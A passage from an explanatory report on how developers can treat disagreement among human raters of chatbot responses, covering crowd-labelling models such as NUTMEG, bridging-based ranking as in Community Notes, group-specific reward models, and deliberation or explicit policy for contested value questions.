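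Kraus and Kroll's case study suggests that raters can disagree widely even when they have good instructions. They asked 80 people whether questions from PRISM called for a subjective or value-based response. Participants received definitions of both terms, an example and a practice question, and the analysis excluded six others who had failed an attention check. Agreement was still low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21.

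The 50 questions were unusually hard, because the researchers chose ones on which two automatic classifiers had disagreed. But these participants only had to say whether a question involved values, which should be easier to agree on than the values themselves. Nobody answered the questions without the definitions, so the study can't show how much the definitions helped.

Rewriting the question is therefore a good first step, and the pilot's written reasons will show whether it is likely to help. Its main drawback is that it requires new votes.

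### Models with more than one valid answer

If the disagreement survives a clear question, the developer can stop grading everyone against the same answer. Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, proposed an early way to do this. They assume that the answers to a task may form several clusters, or schools of thought, each of which may be reasonable. Their method has three steps:

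1. For each task, measure how far apart every two workers' answers are, and turn the distance into a probability that the two belong to the same school.
2. Add up these probabilities to get the expected size of each worker's school on that task.
3. Find a reliability for each worker and a clarity for each task that best reproduce all the sizes through the formula

expected school size = worker's reliability × task's clarity

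The method never treats any answer as correct, but it still gives raters higher reliability for belonging to larger schools. Suppose it groups the ten raters from the earlier example perfectly, and nobody makes a slip. On the 60 ordinary statements, all ten raters belong to one school. On the 40 contested ones, the A raters form a school of seven and the B raters a school of three. The B raters' reliability is then about 88% of the A raters'. That is much fairer than scores of 0.59 and 0.95, but if all the statements were contested, the figure would fall to 43%.

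This bias showed up in Tian and Zhu's own data. They gave 402 workers nine image tasks, including counting the people in a picture that contained 65 human-shaped drawings. A small group answered zero, presumably because they thought drawings of people weren't people. The method always rated those who answered 65 as more reliable, because they formed the larger cluster. Tian and Zhu count this as an advantage over a rival method that sometimes favoured the zero group, depending on where its calculations started. That is reasonable for a counting task, but on a contested value statement, the same bias would rate a small camp as less reliable because of its size.

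The method also needs tasks with many possible answers, since two careless people will often agree by chance on a single yes-or-no question. Tian and Zhu avoided this by treating a set of 12 images as one task. A developer could do the same with a dozen statements about end-of-life care.

*Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a later model that estimates a separate answer for each cluster of workers. The model then treats the largest cluster's answer as correct, because most of the test questions were simple and had mainstream answers. The paper notes that choosing the most expert cluster instead might reveal a knowledgeable minority. That could help with the hospice statement, where some raters know Medicare's rules. Where raters sincerely disagree about values, the developer can keep every cluster's answer instead of choosing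 one.

### Scoring raters within groups

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tried to remove careless answers while keeping disagreements between groups. Their model is closely related to MACE, one of the scores that Fleisig and colleagues tested on known spammers. MACE assumes one true answer per item, whereas NUTMEG assumes one per item for each group. A rater with competence θ gives their own group's answer with probability θ and otherwise answers from habit:

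P(rater answers v) = θ × [1 if v is the group's answer, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) × h(v)

Here h(v) is how often the rater gives answer v when not paying attention. The fitting procedure estimates the groups' answers and the raters' competence together, so it doesn't need a list of correct answers.

In a simple version of the idea, the developer compares each rater with the majority of their own group. Among the ten raters, this raises the B raters' score from 0.59 to 0.95, the same as the A raters'. The coin-flipper, who also scored 0.59 before, stays near 0.6, so the score now distinguishes the B raters from someone answering at random.

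Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, with 150 raters divided 80/20 into two groups and five judgements on each of 500 items. Its competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed on more items, the older methods became worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. The simulated raters always gave their group's answer when they were paying attention, as NUTMEG assumes, so these results show that the method works when its assumptions hold.

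Recovering a small group's answers takes many judgements per item. In a simulation with 10% careless answers, NUTMEG recovered 92% of the minority's answers from five judgements per item when the minority made up 30% of the raters. When the minority made up 10%, NUTMEG did not reach 92% even with 15 judgements per item. This is partly because, if the developer assigns raters at random, about 59% of items with five judgements will have none from a 10% minority, as will about 21% of items with 15. Making sure that each group judges each item is cheaper than buying more judgements from everyone.

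NUTMEG can fill these gaps from the missing group's answers to other items that the remaining groups answered as they did this one. This is risky for value statements. If no B rater judged the statement about telling patients the truth, B's usual response to statements that A endorses is weak evidence of what B thinks about this one. Ivey and colleagues left the gaps unfilled when they trained models on real data.

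Those models predicted how different demographic groups would judge the politeness and offensiveness of texts. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels matched the spread of new raters' answers better than training on majority votes, MACE's labels or every individual label. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. Ivey and colleagues suggest that disagreements about offensiveness didn't follow the demographic groups. For example, only some people minded swearing in an encouraging message.

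### Choosing the groups

NUTMEG requires someone to choose groups of raters who differ in what they think, and demographics may be a poor way to choose them. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistent raters were. This finding does little to undermine NUTMEG, because two groups can be equally consistent and still hold opposite views.

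The PluriHarms finding that demographics explain little of the variation in harm ratings is more relevant, because it concerns the ratings themselves. So is Ali and colleagues' finding that Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was only 0.33 to 0.44 within each of the six gender, political and ethnic groups they compared. NUTMEG assumes that all attentive members of a group give the same answer, so it would treat much of this disagreement as carelessness. A conservative who sincerely disagrees with most conservatives would get a low score for the same reason that a B rater would under the original filter.

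If the developer divides the ten raters by a trait unrelated to their views, each group will usually still have an A majority, and the B raters will again score around 0.6. Groups that are too narrow make scores too high. A rater in a group of one always agrees with the group, so even someone who clicks at random gets a perfect score.

Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could group raters by how they answer instead of by demographics, though they didn't test this. The separate set of value questions proposed for the pilot would work for this. Before using the groups to score anyone, the developer should check that the groups predict answers to statements that weren't used to form them. If they don't, scoring within groups adds complexity without protecting dissent.

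### Rewarding agreement across groups

Another approach gives credit for support from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, the system that lets users of X, formerly Twitter, add context to misleading posts. Users rate each other's notes, and the system looks for notes that people with different outlooks find helpful. This is called bridging-based ranking. The basic published model is

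predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the average rating. The intercept i(rater) is how generous the rater is in general, and the intercept i(note) is how helpful the note is after accounting for the other terms. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint factor, f, which can be positive or negative. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ.

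The system learns all these numbers from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. It fits them to predict the ratings accurately, with a penalty for large values that is heavier for the intercepts than for the viewpoint factors. If only one camp likes a note, the model can fit the ratings with a smaller penalty by using the viewpoint factors and leaving the note's intercept low. If both camps like it, the viewpoint factors can't account for the ratings, so the intercept has to rise. The basic model classes a note as helpful when its intercept reaches 0.40.

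The table applies the formula to invented chatbot responses about ageing parents. It assumes that 70% of raters have a viewpoint factor of +1 and the other 30% have −1, that μ is 0.5, and that all raters are equally generous. It leaves out the penalties.

| Response | Approval, larger camp | Approval, smaller camp | Overall approval | Intercept | Viewpoint factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says children must take in their parents | 95% | 5% | 68% | 0 | 0.45 |
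| Says they have no such duty | 5% | 95% | 32% | 0 | −0.45 |
| Sets out both views | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Says Medicare pays for long-term nursing-home care | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.40 | 0 |

The first two responses get the same intercept although one has more than twice the support of the other, so the size of the camps no longer determines the result. This holds only if the camps stay at +1 and −1. Adding a constant to every rater's viewpoint factor and adjusting the notes' intercepts to match leaves all the predictions unchanged, so only the penalties fix the midpoint. When one camp supplies most of the ratings, the midpoint may drift towards it, so a developer should check the results on a sample with equal numbers from each camp.

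The response about Medicare gets the highest intercept, but it is wrong, because Medicare generally doesn't cover long-term residential care. Agreement between people who usually differ is better evidence than agreement within one camp, since a shared party or religion is less likely to explain it, but both camps can still make the same mistake.

Bridging works least well when no answer appeals to both sides. Community Notes can then show no note, but a chatbot has to say something. If its training rewards only approval from both sides, it may learn to give vague answers, such as that families should care about each other, which everyone can endorse but which help nobody decide what to do. A filter that removed feedback with low bridging scores would also discard the contested statements that the developer wanted to protect. A bridging model with a single viewpoint factor also misses disputes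 that cut across the main division. When raters agree about politics but disagree about elder care, for example, their disagreement may look like random variation.

Bridging looks more promising as a way to choose the statements on which to score raters. In the ten-rater example, B raters scored 0.95 when the scoring set contained no contested statements. A developer could use bridging to find statements that both camps judge alike, fact-check them, and grade raters on those alone. The developer could then keep the careful raters' votes on everything else. This would protect sincere dissent without demographic labels. It would miss raters who are careful on easy statements and careless on hard ones, as well as coordinated groups that behave normally until they reach their targets.

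### Keeping the split in the reward model

Even with the feedback protected, a reward model that gives each response a single score hides the disagreement. A distributional reward model predicts a range of opinion for each response, as some of the models trained by Zhang and colleagues did. A group-specific model predicts a separate score for each group. On a contested statement in the ten-rater example, it would learn a gap of 2.94 in favour of A's line for group A and the same gap the other way for group B. Combining the two groups' predicted preferences in proportion to group size gives a 68/32 split, which matches the raters' actual choices.

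The developer still has to decide what the chatbot should say. Suppose affirming the duty scores 2 with group A and −2 with group B, denying it scores the reverse, and setting out both views scores 0.5 with each. If the developer weights the groups 70/30 and picks the response with the highest average, the chatbot affirms the duty, which averages 0.8. If the developer instead picks the response whose lowest group score is highest, the chatbot sets out both views. The second rule protects small groups, but it also lets any group block a response by disliking it strongly enough.

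The second rule also has a technical problem. Bradley-Terry training determines only the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to all of group B's scores would fit the votes equally well but change which group has the lowest score. The developer needs a common reference point, such as a response that every group considers barely acceptable.

A chatbot can also give several reasonable answers, vary its answers in proportion to how common each opinion is, or adapt to a perspective that the user chooses. Ali and colleagues mention all three as existing proposals that remain largely theoretical. Adapting to the user respects dissent but may mean that people hear only their own side.

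Ali and colleagues provide the main experimental evidence for keeping divided feedback. When they compared ways to handle disagreement, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. They trained seven models with one to 14 billion parameters, all versions without the usual safety restrictions, and pooled the results. GPT-4o-mini's toxicity scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses.

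Majority voting was a weak baseline, though. Each response had an average of only 3.1 raters, who used a five-point scale. Two raters who disagree always tie, and so do three who choose three different points. If answers were spread evenly over the scale, three raters would all differ 48% of the time. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so their majority label was often one person's rating. This probably explains why majority voting did barely better than a single rater's judgement.

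Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping every one, even though it doesn't preserve disagreement, because a 1 and a 5 have the same average as two 3s. Averaging does preserve some information about how strongly people felt, and another experiment in the study suggests that this information matters. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, by 0.225 when the scale was reduced to three points, and by 0.198 when it was reduced to two. The study is therefore good evidence for keeping the strength of people's judgements, but weaker evidence that their disagreement matters.

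It also measured toxicity in models that each learned one way of responding. Toxicity is a reasonable measure of safety, but it can't show whether people on both sides of a contested question would find the models' answers fair.

### Deliberation and policy decisions

Some disputes require a decision that no scoring method can provide. A medical chatbot, for example, has to respond somehow when a family asks it to hide a diagnosis from a patient, whatever share of raters supports each side. The developer can ask a group of people to discuss the question, or set a policy and take responsibility for it.

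Discussion is most useful when people may be missing facts or misunderstanding each other. In the simplest form, which Kraus and Kroll call harmonization, annotators talk through each disagreement or a further annotator breaks the tie. This suits a task that needs one reference answer, but on a value question it can produce an apparent consensus that hides a real minority, because people may give in when they are outnumbered or want to finish. The developer should record private answers and reasons before and after the discussion, and keep any remaining dissent. If the result will bind the chatbot, the participants also need to represent the people it will affect, and a few paid raters who happen to be available probably won't.

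A policy decision is quicker and can make it clearer who is choosing. In Kraus and Kroll's case study, a company was choosing between two classifiers to block unsuitable questions to a workplace assistant. Out of 7,795 questions, the stricter classifier flagged 988 that the other let through, and the reverse happened only 23 times. Participants thought most of the 50 disputed questions they saw called for subjective or value-based answers, and Kraus and Kroll concluded that the stricter classifier fitted users' preferences better.

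That conclusion needs an extra premise. Participants said what kind of answer a question required, not whether the assistant should refuse to answer it. Someone could easily think that a question about religion calls for a personal opinion and still want help with it. The conclusion partly depends on the company's view that a workplace tool should avoid such questions, and a policy should state a premise like that openly.

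Once there is a policy, raters can judge whether responses follow it, and agreement among them becomes a reasonable measure of quality again. The developer should store these judgements separately from people's own views. Otherwise a later team may mistake compliance with the policy for evidence that everyone supports it. Someone should review the policy from time to time, particularly if decisions keep going against the same group.

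Discussion and policy-making are too slow for thousands of items, so they make the most sense for disputes that affect many conversations or could do serious harm. For the rest, the developer can choose a faster treatment based on the cause of the disagreement.

| Cause of disagreement | How to recognise it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Failed attention checks, impossibly fast answers, errors on statements that both camps judge alike | Remove the judgements, or the rater if there are many |
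| No view on the question | Answers that change at random when the item comes up again | Offer "no preference" and drop the item without penalising the rater |
| Unclear question or missing detail | Written reasons that refer to different criteria or different cases | Rewrite the question and collect new votes |
| Factual mistake | A false premise that the developer can check | Correct the premise or use the checked answer, even if most raters reject it |
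| Different tastes in length or style | Reasons about presentation, with agreement on content | Keep the split, or let users choose a style |
| Conflict of values between known groups | Stable answers that differ by group after the question is clear | Score raters within groups and train on each group's answers |
| Conflict of values with no known groups | Stable answers, but no grouping that predicts them | Score raters on other statements and keep every careful vote |
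| Conflict of values where the chatbot must act one way | Stable disagreement about a decision that affects many people or risks serious harm | Hold a representative deliberation or set an explicit policy, and record the dissent |
| Coordinated voting | Ordinary answers elsewhere and matching votes on a few targets, with evidence of coordination beyond the votes | Investigate the accounts before removing anything, because a sincere minority can produce the same votes |
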